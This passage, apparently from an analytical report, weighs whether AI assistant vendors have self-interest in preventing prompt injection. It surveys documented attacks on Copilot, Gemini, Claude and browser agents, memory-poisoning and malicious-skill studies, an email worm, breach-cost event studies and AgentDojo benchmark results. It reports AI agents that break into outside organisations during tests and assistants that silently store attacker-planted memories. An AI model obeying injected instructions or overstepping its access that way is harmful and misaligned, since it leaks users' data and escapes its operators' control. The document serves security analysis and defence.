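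Google responded with more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues separately estimated what a set of defences they recommended would achieve. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of work. The average falls to

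(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.17

The average of the six scores is about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one score were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and the six most dangerous attacks would go back from medium risk to high. The estimate therefore depends on how hard it is to get past the defences, which the researchers judged without testing.

As with email, inviting a thousand people takes hardly more work than inviting one. Users can set their calendars to accept invitations only from known senders, but Nassi and colleagues doubt that many do.

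### Demonstrations on other products

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a comparable flaw in 2025. The security company Aim Labs found it and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only had to send an email, and the victim did not have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine documents, follow the instructions in it, and put confidential text into the web address of an image. The victim's software would then load the image automatically, sending the text to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

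In January 2026 another company, Miggo Security, described a leak from Gemini that also began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked about the day's schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in some workplaces. Google fixed this too. The data left through the calendar itself, so stricter handling of web addresses would not have prevented the leak.

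Assistants that operate a web browser expose more to an attacker, because the user is already logged in to many sites. In June 2026 the security company LayerX attacked six AI browsers and browser add-ons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two making five. Once an assistant began to act as if the usual rules did not apply, the game directed it to copy login credentials from the victim's private code repository. All six assistants copied the credentials, which were harmless test data, without objecting. OpenAI fixed the problem in its Atlas browser, but LayerX found that Anthropic's fix for the Claude extension did not work.

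LayerX's result is good evidence for premise 1, since the same trick worked on products from six vendors. However, the trick only worked if the assistant visited LayerX's page, whereas an attack sent by email or calendar invitation reaches the victim without that step.

Researchers from the company Zenity used invitations, emails and social media posts against five browser assistants, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) lists what they achieved:

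- In Perplexity's Comet, a calendar invitation led to control of the whole computer in about five seconds. The researchers could also steal every password in the user's password manager and change its master password.
- In Atlas, they ordered something cheap from Amazon and then persuaded Amazon's own shopping assistant to swap it for an Xbox. They also made private code public.
- The Claude extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge. It could also log in to accounts that require a one-time code, by waiting for the code to arrive by email.
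- In Microsoft Edge, an invitation sent Copilot to a website that ran malicious software in the background.
- In Chrome, they made Gemini delete rented servers.

A bank or an online shop may rely on the one-time codes to stop a thief who has stolen a password. An assistant with access to the mailbox can fetch the code, so this second check adds no protection.

Gemini in Chrome resisted the attacks best. The researchers could not reach the user's local files through it, and they got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces that Gemini put back together. Perplexity has fixed the flaw that let an attacker take over the computer, and Google was the only one of the five vendors to patch everything Zenity had reported to it. These results suggest that Google's defences had made attacks harder since 2025, but the researchers still got past the defences of a large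 vendor that had been working on this problem for over a year.

### The four attacks of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. The best documented case concerns Claude for Chrome, the extension that lets Anthropic's assistant work in a user's browser.

A rogue browser extension that can run code on Anthropic's website can start Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks by forging a user's click. There are nine of these tasks, and three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Each starts when the user clicks a particular button, but Manifold Security found that the software never checks whether a person made the click. By default, Claude still asks for approval before it reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently.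 The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw in the current version of Claude for Chrome, and Anthropic had not patched it by July 14. Until it is patched, users can turn off "Act without asking" and review which other extensions may read or change data on Anthropic's site.

Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, but it differs from what happened to Maria. The attacker cannot choose the wording, because Anthropic had already limited outside callers to its nine tasks after an earlier flaw. The model behaves correctly, since it carries out a task that Anthropic wrote. The mistake is in the ordinary software around the model, and the researchers say that one extra line of code would correct it. The attack worked the same with three different Claude models, and better training would not prevent it. An attacker who started a task that reads mail would still need some way to collect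 what Claude had read.

Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) summarises the other three. In one, an attacker sends an email with false instructions, which the assistant saves in its long-term memory and uses later. Another team, which included the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear, showed that fewer than ten malicious training examples can lead a model to write insecure code while it otherwise seems to work normally. This endangers people who use AI for programming and is less relevant to assistants that read mail. In the third, the company PromptArmor found that connectors often gain new functions through updates that the user does not control. A connector that could only read a calendar when the user approved it might later be able to send messages too.

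### How one text becomes a lasting compromise

Maria's attacker only had to get text in front of her assistant and have it send one document. The attack ends once she deletes the email. More ambitious attacks have more steps, which *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay on Schneier on Security, divides into seven stages. "Promptware" means text, images or sound designed to work as malicious software when a model processes them. In security, a "kill chain" is the steps of an attack, which defenders study to find places to interrupt it. Bruce Schneier wrote the essay with Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi, who also led the Gemini study.

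1. **Initial access.** The malicious text enters the model's input, for example through an email.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model to do things that its training would normally make it refuse. This uses the same techniques as a jailbreak.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The model reveals which accounts, tools and data it can reach. In older kinds of attack this usually comes before the break-in, whereas here the attacker can let the victim's own assistant do it afterwards.
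4. **Persistence.** The text lodges in the assistant's memory or in files it reads regularly, so that it takes effect again in later sessions.
5. **Command and control.** The assistant fetches fresh instructions from the internet, and the attacker can change the aim of the attack while it is under way.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other apps, devices or people.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker gets what they came for, such as data, money or control of a device.

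The Zoom attack on Gemini went through five of these stages. The invitation gave the attacker access, the delayed instruction overcame Gemini's restrictions, the event stayed in the calendar, the attack moved from the assistant to the Zoom app, and the attacker got the video. Nassi and his co-authors did not demonstrate reconnaissance or command and control. Persistence was rather weak, because the user could end it by deleting one odd-looking event, whereas a false entry in the assistant's own memory would be harder to find.

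### False memories

Suppose the stranger's email to Maria had led her assistant to save a false new account number for her main supplier, instead of asking for a bank statement. Nothing would go wrong until three weeks later, when she asked the assistant to pay the supplier and it used the saved number. By then the email might be gone, and the assistant would treat the number as a fact about her business.

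Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how well malicious emails can plant false memories in assistants. Their main target was OpenClaw, a free assistant that people can run on their own computers and that keeps its memory in text files. Each test used a real mail server, with one malicious email among harmless ones. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant saved the false memory, its messages to the user gave no sign of this, and the memory influenced what it did in a later session.

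The researchers first wrote emails that just asked the assistant to save something quietly, with or without well-known tricks. These failed in all 56 test cases against both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then trained a separate model to write the emails. It practised on an imitation assistant and earned points when the assistant saved a false memory and revealed nothing in its reply. The trained model then wrote one email for each case, without seeing how the real target reacted or being able to try again.

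| Model in the assistant | Success when the assistant checked mail by itself | Success when the user asked it to check |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

All six models did worse when they checked mail by themselves, which is the mode vendors now advertise. In that mode an assistant may message the user only when it finds something urgent, so the user sees fewer signs of an attack.

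The figure for MiniMax is low because the model tended to write out its reasoning in full, which revealed what it was doing. It still saved the false memory in 98.2% of the cases in which the user had asked it to check the mail. GPT-5.4 gave short answers that did not mention saving the memory. Users generally prefer short answers, so a vendor that shortens its assistant's answers to please them may make such attacks harder to notice.

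The emails also worked on assistants that the attack-writing model had not practised on. With GPT-5.4, the success rate in unprompted mail checks was 80.4% on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which assistant the victim uses, which again supports premise 1. The models usually saved false memories about computer security, but sometimes declined to act on them later.

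These are laboratory results from 56 cases, and other language models judged whether each attack had succeeded. OpenClaw is a real product, but a large vendor may put protections around its own assistant that OpenClaw lacks. The researchers also assumed that users do not read the assistant's memory files, which seems realistic for most people. The simple emails failed, so an attacker needs some skill to write effective ones, or must get them from somebody who has it. Once someone has trained a model to write them, however, each further email costs very little.

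### Malicious skills

Users can also install the attacker's text themselves. Many assistants accept "skills", which are folders with instructions, and sometimes small programs, for a particular kind of task, such as making presentations in a certain format. Anyone can publish a skill, and the assistant loads its instructions whenever the task comes up.

A skill is harder to screen for attacks than an email because skills are supposed to contain instructions. If an email tells an assistant to upload files, the instruction itself is suspicious. In a skill for handling documents, an instruction to back up each file to a central server looks normal, and whether it is harmful depends on who owns the server.

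In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions into 23 skills and tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the plainly harmful instructions, presented as a security measure, was to lock the user's documents, send the passwords to the attacker and delete the originals. Agents carried out between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the plainly harmful instructions. For ambiguous instructions, such as one to back up the user's files, the range was 41% (Haiku) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash). These figures are harder to interpret, since some users would want their files backed up. But the agents still sometimes carried out the action when the researchers added a rule that explicitly prohibited it.

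Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a program that came with the skill. For ambiguous attacks, the success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8%, in many cases because the agent ran the program without reading it. The position of the malicious line in the file also mattered, so an attacker can improve the odds by trying several places.

Schmotz and colleagues tested programming agents, and an assistant for mail and shopping might do better or worse. Their models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more resistant. But the way skills spread does not depend on the model. People seek out popular skills themselves, so an attacker does not have to reach each victim individually, as with email. One malicious update could reach all of a skill's users at once, and the same concern applies to the connectors that PromptArmor examined.

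### A worm that travels between mail assistants

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested whether an email could spread from one assistant to the next without further help from the attacker. They named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first to spread across the internet.

The worm depends on how mail assistants find background information. When a user asks for a draft, the assistant searches the mailbox for messages on similar subjects and gives them to the model with the request. Suppose Maria has the malicious email in her mailbox and asks for a reply to a customer. If the search returns that email, the model follows the instructions in it and writes a draft containing a normal answer, a copy of the instructions, and private details from Maria's other mail. When Maria sends the draft, the customer's assistant stores it, and the process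 can start again in the customer's mailbox.

The researchers built their own mail program because they did not want to release a worm into real products. They filled it with messages from 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. Each employee's mailbox held 100 genuine messages and the worm. In 3,000 trials, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote new messages from a subject line, expanded short drafts and answered incoming mail.

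With 20 retrieved messages per request, the whole sequence succeeded about 20% of the time for replies and expanded drafts, and the researchers conclude that the worm would reach a new mailbox with roughly every fifth email. The worm succeeded less often when the model wrote new messages from a subject line alone. It began with a paragraph about Enron to make it resemble the employees' mail, but the subject lines rarely contained the company's name.

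That rate is high largely because the mailboxes were small. The search returned 20 of 101 messages, so picking messages at random would also have found the worm about 20% of the time. In another test, the search returned 70% of the mailbox and found the best version of the worm 77% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. A version that opened with general greetings came up in 19.5% of searches. In a mailbox with 10,000 messages, a random selection of 20 would include the worm once in 500 requests. An attacker who knew what the victim often writes about could do better, but one email in five is probably much too high for a real mailbox.

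Assistants copied the worm more reliably than they retrieved it. The researchers passed it through chains of 20 mailboxes, this time making sure that each assistant read it. The model copied the instructions word for word and added private data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other messages the model had to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed close to 100% throughout. About a quarter of the email addresses in the stolen data were wrong, even with only ten messages to read.

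The test system differed from a real product in other ways too. The copied instructions were visible in the draft, so Maria would have had to send a strange email without reading it. The private details went to her contacts and not to the attacker, so the leak could embarrass her but would not enrich the attacker. The models are from 2024. The researchers also built a detector that caught every copy of the original worm in their tests.

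Some of these limits have weakened since. Zenity's researchers got the Claude extension to send phishing emails without the user's knowledge, so a worm may no longer need a careless person to press "send". Nassi and colleagues outlined, but did not build, a version for Gemini in which the assistant would send the stolen mail and the victim's contacts to the attacker's server, and new emails would then go out to those contacts. Each part of a working worm has been possible on some product at some time, but the parts are still far from all working together on one widely used product.

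### What happens outside the laboratory

OpenClaw gives some idea of what criminals do when an assistant quickly becomes popular. After its rise in early 2026, security companies found hundreds of malicious skills in its public store. Many included instructions for the user to first install an extra program, which stole passwords. The criminals were therefore deceiving the user at least as much as the assistant, using a method much older than LLMs. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had already shown that he could put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the store's most downloaded skill.

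Internet scans also found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach, often because their owners had set them up carelessly. This count doesn't show how many installations were attacked or what anybody lost. China's industry ministry warned about the risks in February, but people kept installing the program.

Searches of the web for hidden instructions have a similar weakness. They can find pages where someone has planted text for AI systems, and repeated searches can show whether the number of such pages is growing. But some of those pages are jokes or tests, and a planted instruction does no harm if every assistant ignores it. The searches also miss private mail and calendars, where the attacks on Maria, Copilot and Gemini began.

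Successful thefts are the hardest to count. Thieves don't disclose them, and victims may never connect a loss with their assistant, so attacks look rarer than they are. Published research also makes assistants look easier to attack than they are, because researchers seldom report the attacks that failed. There is no good way to tell which error is larger. Nassi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attacks on machine-learning systems had seldom occurred outside research, which they saw as one reason companies underestimated them.

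None of these studies and reports documents a mass hack of personal assistants. The attacks on Gemini, Copilot and the browser assistants were demonstrations. Criminals did use malicious OpenClaw skills, but these mostly relied on users to install the harmful program. A mass hack may have gone unnoticed or unreported, but premise 1 so far rests on what researchers have shown to be possible.

Earlier in 2026, researchers at the company Koi found a flaw that let any malicious website send instructions to Claude for Chrome as soon as a user visited the site, without a click. The extension had more than 3 million users at the time, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, and it could act on sites where users were logged in. An attacker who placed attack code on a busy website could have reached many users in a day. Anthropic patched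 the flaw after Koi reported it.

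## What past hacks cost vendors and how assistant vendors have responded

Nobody has documented a mass hack of personal assistants, so nobody knows what one would cost the vendor. Premises 2 and 3 of the self-interest argument are that this cost would be high and that it would make the vendor invest in prevention. The evidence for both comes from other companies, which lost their customers' data or sold software with security flaws. Economists have studied hundreds of these cases, mostly by looking at share prices.

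### How an event study works

A company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn, so the price falls if news of a hack makes them expect fines or fewer customers. Share prices also move every day for unrelated reasons. To separate out the effect of the news, economists use an event study, which estimates how the price would have moved without the news and treats the difference between that and the actual movement as the effect.

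Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches*, applied the method to companies that had exposed personal data. For each company they took 92 trading days shortly before the announcement and worked out how its share price usually moved with the stock market. The abnormal return on a given day is

AR = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the percentage change in the company's share price and M is the percentage change in the market. β measures how strongly the share price follows the market, and α is its usual change when the market doesn't move. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a 1% fall in the market should lower the share price by 1.2%. If the share price falls 2% instead, the abnormal return is −0.8%. One such result may be chance, so economists average over many companies. They also add up the abnormal returns of several days, in case the news takes time to spread.

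The method needs a listed company, a known date and no other important news at the time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that share prices reflect only the cost investors expect, which may differ from the actual cost, and that the sample excludes unannounced breaches.

### How far share prices fall

The research closest to the situation of an assistant's vendor is by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal, who studied companies that sold flawed software. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* and a 2007 article based on it cover 147 announcements of security flaws in 18 vendors' products between 1999 and 2004. On the day of the announcement, the vendor's shares did about 0.6% worse than expected given the overall market, an average loss of $860 million in market value. The shares fell further if the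 vendor had no patch ready.

Most other studies concern companies that attackers broke into. Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004) examined 66 internet security breaches from 1996 to 2001 and found that the companies lost 2.1% of their market value within two days, or $1.65 billion per breach. That loss may reflect the dot-com boom as much as the breaches. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significant loss across their whole sample, and stronger reactions during the boom than after it.

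Acquisti and colleagues studied 79 breach announcements made from 2000 to early 2006. The companies' shares lost an average of 0.41% on the day of the announcement and 0.58% by the end of the next day, though 42% of the companies did no worse than expected. Shares lost 2.7% on the day after the nine breaches that exposed more than 500,000 people, while breaches that exposed fewer than 100,000 had no measurable effect. When an outside company was responsible for the breach, shares fell in only about a quarter of cases. These groups are small, and the effect of outside responsibility was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for other differences. Still, a vendor whose assistant leaks data through another company's connector might hope that investors would be similarly lenient.

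Later estimates vary widely. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018) summarises research by Kamiya and colleagues on 188 attacks between 2005 and 2014. Companies' market value fell by 1.12%, or $607 million on average, when they lost personal data such as bank details. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) puts the average loss from a data breach below 0.3%.

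Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to report any security incident that matters to investors. Block (2025) examined 54 of these reports in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the report and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost an average of 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Google, Meta and Microsoft are all above that threshold. Block did not adjust for overall market movements, so part of these changes may be unrelated to the hacks.

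The dollar amounts can be roughly compared with the hypothetical $30 million safeguard. That safeguard lowers the yearly risk of a hack by one percentage point, so it is worth one hundredth of what a hack would cost the vendor.

| Source of the estimate | Average loss to shareholders | Yearly value of the safeguard to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | $1.65 billion | $16.5 million |
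| Telang and Wattal | $860 million | $8.6 million |
| Kamiya and colleagues, in NBER's summary | $607 million | $6.1 million |
| Acquisti and colleagues | $10 million | $0.1 million |

The last figure is so low because the largest companies in that sample hardly lost anything. None of the four figures would justify the safeguard. But most of these events were far smaller than a mass hack of an assistant with 100 million users would be. In Acquisti's sample, the median breach exposed 95,000 people.

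Equifax, a credit-reporting company, is a better guide to what a catastrophe would cost. In 2017 it disclosed that hackers had taken the records of more than 140 million Americans, and its shares dropped 18.4%, according to Smith in *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think*. Investors lost about $3 billion of the company's roughly $17 billion value, and the shares fell further over the following week. Reducing the yearly risk of such a loss by one percentage point would be worth at least $31 million a year, just enough to pay for the safeguard. Premise 2 therefore looks sound for a catastrophe but much weaker for a hack of ordinary size.

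### Whether the loss lasts

Share prices often recover within weeks. *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price* (Dissent, 2018), a post on DataBreaches.Net, reports a study by Russell Lange and Eric Burger in which breached companies were 1.13% behind similar companies after three days but 0.05% ahead after 14. ChoicePoint, a data broker that let criminals see more than 163,000 credit reports, took longer to recover. Its shares fell from $46 to less than $38 in a few weeks and were back at the old level a year after the incident.

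It is hard to tell whether a loss has disappeared or has just become impossible to measure. In Acquisti's study, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) was about 0.2 percentage points for one day. If each day's movements are independent, the standard error grows to 0.2 × √11, or about 0.7 points, over eleven days. A permanent loss of 0.6% would then be too small to distinguish from chance.

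Researchers disagree about the longer-term effects of hacks. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) cites a finding by Lending, Minnick and Schorno that breached companies' shares did 3.5% worse than expected over a year. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (2021), Tosun followed companies for up to five years after 58 breaches and found no significant change in their performance, though they changed their research spending, dividends and chief executives' pay. Kamiya and colleagues found that sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points at companies that lost personal data, and that attacked companies' credit ratings stayed lower for three years.

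Studies disagree partly because they cover different cases. One that includes lost laptops will find smaller effects than one limited to stolen bank details. An assistant with mailbox access can reach bank details, so the results of Kamiya and colleagues are probably the most relevant.

Their sales figure is also the closest available measure of how many customers leave after a hack. Sales growth fell by 3.2 points, whereas in the invented example seven in ten users would have to leave before the vendor had reason to buy every worthwhile safeguard. The drop was larger for retailers, at 5.4 points, perhaps because shoppers can easily go elsewhere. Switching is harder for a user with years of memories stored in an assistant. But assistant users may also have more reason to leave, because a hack doesn't make a shop's goods any worse, whereas an assistant that steals from its user has failed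 at the job it was bought for.

In 2013, hackers stole the personal information of nearly 70 million customers from the retailer Target. The costs directly related to the attack, including settlements, came to $292 million. Even in this famous case, the full cost is hard to determine. NBER attributes a drop in yearly earnings from $5.52 billion to $3.94 billion to lost customers, the cost of the response and money set aside for lawsuits, but Target was also losing heavily on an expansion into Canada at the time.

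### What share prices leave out

Losses to users and third parties affect a company's share price only if investors expect the company to pay for them or lose customers over them. Smith, who co-wrote *Much Ado about Nothing*, cites an official estimate that cyberattacks cost the American economy at least $57 billion in 2016, although most breached companies suffered little. He thinks this helps explain why so few large companies spend much on defence. Jason Spaltro gave this reasoning when he was head of information security at Sony: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss."

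If the $1 million counts only Sony's loss, the safeguard may still have been worth its price.

Event studies estimate only the company's own loss, but the case for liability depends on how that loss compares with everyone else's. A 1% fall in the share price might account for most of the total harm if thieves stole a list of email addresses, but only a small part of it if they emptied bank accounts.

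Investors may also react too little to breaches. A commentary from New York University's Stern School of Business suggests that investors consider them immaterial or have learned from earlier cases to ignore them. Much of the money in shares is now in index funds, which buy and hold shares automatically. The commentary calls the results "profoundly discouraging" for people who count on markets to discipline companies.

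When a company's share price falls after a hack, the fall alone doesn't show whether investors fear legal penalties or lost customers. ChoicePoint had to pay $15 million in penalties at a time when it earned $143 million a year, and a company that expects such a penalty has a legal reason to improve its security. The best evidence that customers matter too comes from *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021). When attackers obtained personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack's out-of-pocket costs. The researchers attribute the excess to damaged reputation, which is the kind of loss the self-interest argument depends on.

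The share-price evidence is thinner for companies that misuse data themselves, because the "privacy breaches" in Acquisti's sample were mostly thefts, losses and careless handling. The paper mentions DoubleClick, an advertising company that planned to link people's web browsing to their offline purchases and lost 20% of its market value in March 2000. Internet shares began to crash that same month, so objections to the plan may explain only some of the fall.

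### Microsoft after the worms

Microsoft is the best-known vendor to have changed course after mass hacks. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in its web-server software, and a second worm, Nimda, followed in September. The consultancy Gartner advised businesses hit by both to consider a competitor's product. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees in a memo called *Trustworthy Computing* to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The company then halted Windows development for about two months while some 8,500 people took training and searched the existing code for flaws, at an estimated cost of $100 million.

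More worms followed in 2003. In January, Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many customers had never installed it. In August, Blaster spread through a Windows flaw that the code review had missed. Microsoft moved engineers from the next version of Windows to Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004 that turned on a firewall by default.

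Much of this supports the self-interest argument. No law required Microsoft to stop work or give away the update. Its yearly revenue grew from about $25 billion in 2001 to about $37 billion in 2004, so it spent the money without first losing large numbers of customers. The fear of losing them seems to have been enough to make it act, even though Microsoft had few serious competitors.

Microsoft was slow to act, though. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft had left it switched off. Turning it on earlier would have protected many home users against Blaster, but it would also have stopped some programs from working and led to some angry calls to customer support. Microsoft accepted these drawbacks only after several worms had shown how much harm leaving the firewall off could do, and its customers had suffered most of that harm.

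Microsoft was also under pressure from the government. In August 2002 it settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, which had accused it of exaggerating the security of its Passport login service. The settlement came after Gates's memo, but privacy groups had filed their complaint in the summer of 2001. Nobody can say how much each pressure contributed.

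Unlike Microsoft, an assistant's vendor can repair most flaws on its own servers, which would have stopped Slammer. But Microsoft's engineers knew how to prevent the flaws they were looking for, and a firewall blocks a worm however it is written. A vendor that halted all other work for two months to deal with prompt injection would have no comparable remedy.

### How assistant vendors handle reported flaws

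Superhuman, which makes an email program with a built-in assistant, responded to a security flaw as supporters of the self-interest argument would expect. Willison described the flaw in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* in January 2026. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a malicious message could make the assistant collect text from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, and submit it to the attacker's Google Form.

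Superhuman had anticipated part of the problem and allowed its program to load images only from approved web addresses. One of them was docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms, and a form will save text included in its web address. When the program tried to load an "image" from that site, it filled in the attacker's form. Willison credits Superhuman for treating the report as urgent and issuing a fix.

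Correcting a list of approved addresses takes little work, though, and so did many of the other repairs that vendors made after researchers reported flaws. These repairs show that a vendor will make a small effort to close a particular route of attack, but not that it will give up a popular feature. Even easy repairs aren't always made quickly. The forged-click flaw in Claude for Chrome could reportedly be fixed with one line of code, but it was still open in mid-July 2026.

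A dispute over the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connectors, involved a more expensive change. The protocol lets an assistant start a connector on the user's computer by running a command. In April 2026, OX Security reported that Anthropic's software for developers runs whatever command it receives, so an attacker who can alter the command can run any program. OX counted more than 150 million downloads of affected software and over 7,000 servers exposed to the internet. It also traced ten flaws in other companies' products to this behaviour. Anthropic reportedly declined to change the behaviour and said developers were responsible for checking the commands.

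Anthropic's position is defensible. A tool for starting programs has to run commands, and the developer of a connector usually knows best which ones are legitimate. Download counts also don't measure how many people were harmed. But leaving the check to thousands of developers makes security depend on the least careful of them, and Anthropic bears little of the loss when one fails. A single restriction in the shared software might break some connectors, which would make Anthropic less popular with the developers who make its assistant more useful. The theory of externalities would predict Anthropic's decision, though this does not prove that these incentives motivated it.

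Vendors also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws privately. A bounty is usually worth the cost, since it brings in outside experts and keeps the flaw from criminals while the vendor repairs it. However, vendors have reportedly paid bounties for attacks on their AI agents without publishing an advisory, the notice that tells customers about a flaw. Without an advisory, Maria has no reason to check whether somebody stole her bank statement before the repair, and a prospective customer cannot compare the vendor's record with a competitor's. Customers may not notice that an advisory is missing if the vendor has already repaired its servers, since they have nothing to install.

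Telang and Wattal found that a vendor lost no more market value when somebody else announced a flaw than when the vendor announced it itself. If nobody announces the flaw, there is no loss at all, so vendors have little financial reason to speak up. Gatzlaff and McCullough, in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth*, studied 77 breaches from 2004 to 2006 and found that once a breach was public, investors reacted worse to companies that were less forthcoming about the details. A vendor that thinks only of its share price would therefore be open about flaws that are bound to come out and keep quiet about the rest.

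Publicity also affects repairs. Researchers commonly give a vendor a few months to fix a flaw, then publish their findings whether or not it has. Superhuman may have acted quickly because it cared about its users, because it expected an embarrassing article, or both.

### When the companies stopped their own work

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The companies' reactions bear on premise 3, although nobody had hacked a user's assistant in these cases. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving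 our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Falling sales cannot explain the pauses, because business was booming at both companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The companies may have feared future losses, regulators, or the danger itself. OpenAI also could not have dealt with the matter quietly, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible.

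These pauses and Microsoft's code review are the strongest support for premise 3, because they show large companies accepting real costs when no law required it. In each case, though, the harm was already public. Premise 3 requires that vendors also spend heavily to prevent hacks that have not yet happened, and the record contains much less evidence of that.

Flaws that researchers reported privately, with no publication deadline and no duty to tell a regulator, would better show whether vendors act out of self-interest or because of outside pressure. If vendors fixed these as quickly as other flaws, even when the fix was expensive, their own interest in security would be the most likely reason. Vendors have the records needed for this comparison but have not published them.

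## What controlled tests show about filters and trained resistance

Premise 4 of the self-interest argument is that a vendor's investment in prevention works. Filters and trained resistance, two of the main defences against prompt injection, are meant to prevent the assistant from following malicious text. Researchers have tested both many times, and the results depend heavily on how hard the tester tried to get past them.

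A filter is often a small language model that reads each email or web page before the assistant does. Its developers train it on harmless text and known attacks to score new text by how much it resembles an attack. The vendor picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

Trained resistance is part of the assistant's own model. Developers train the model on tasks in which a fetched email or page contains a planted instruction, to make it more likely to carry on with the user's task. They hope it will also ignore planted instructions unlike those in its training. It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and add reminders to its input, for example by repeating the user's request after the fetched text.

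### A simulated mailbox

Tests of these defences usually start with AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools for an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel service and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026, *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*).

In each security test, the agent receives a legitimate request, such as summarising some messages. The data it must read contains a planted instruction that serves an attacker, such as sending a login code to a stranger. The tester records whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and whether it completed the user's. Over many tests, these results give an attack success rate and a measure of useful work. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a guide to running the benchmark, describes measuring both as the benchmark's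 purpose. Both measures are necessary because an assistant that refused to open any email would be safe from attacks planted there but could not summarise the user's messages.

Other testers have since built on AgentDojo. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent several days correcting errors in it and adding more damaging tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* lists some of these, including running a malicious program, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. Newer benchmarks specialise in attacks that plant false memories or split their instructions across several web pages. *INFUSE* (October 2026) measures useful work with and without an attack, which shows how much the attack disrupts the user's task.

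### Attacks written to beat the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can only show that it stops those attacks. CAISI demonstrated this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that was then among the best at resisting the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's office tasks. On office tasks they had set aside for testing, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's software.

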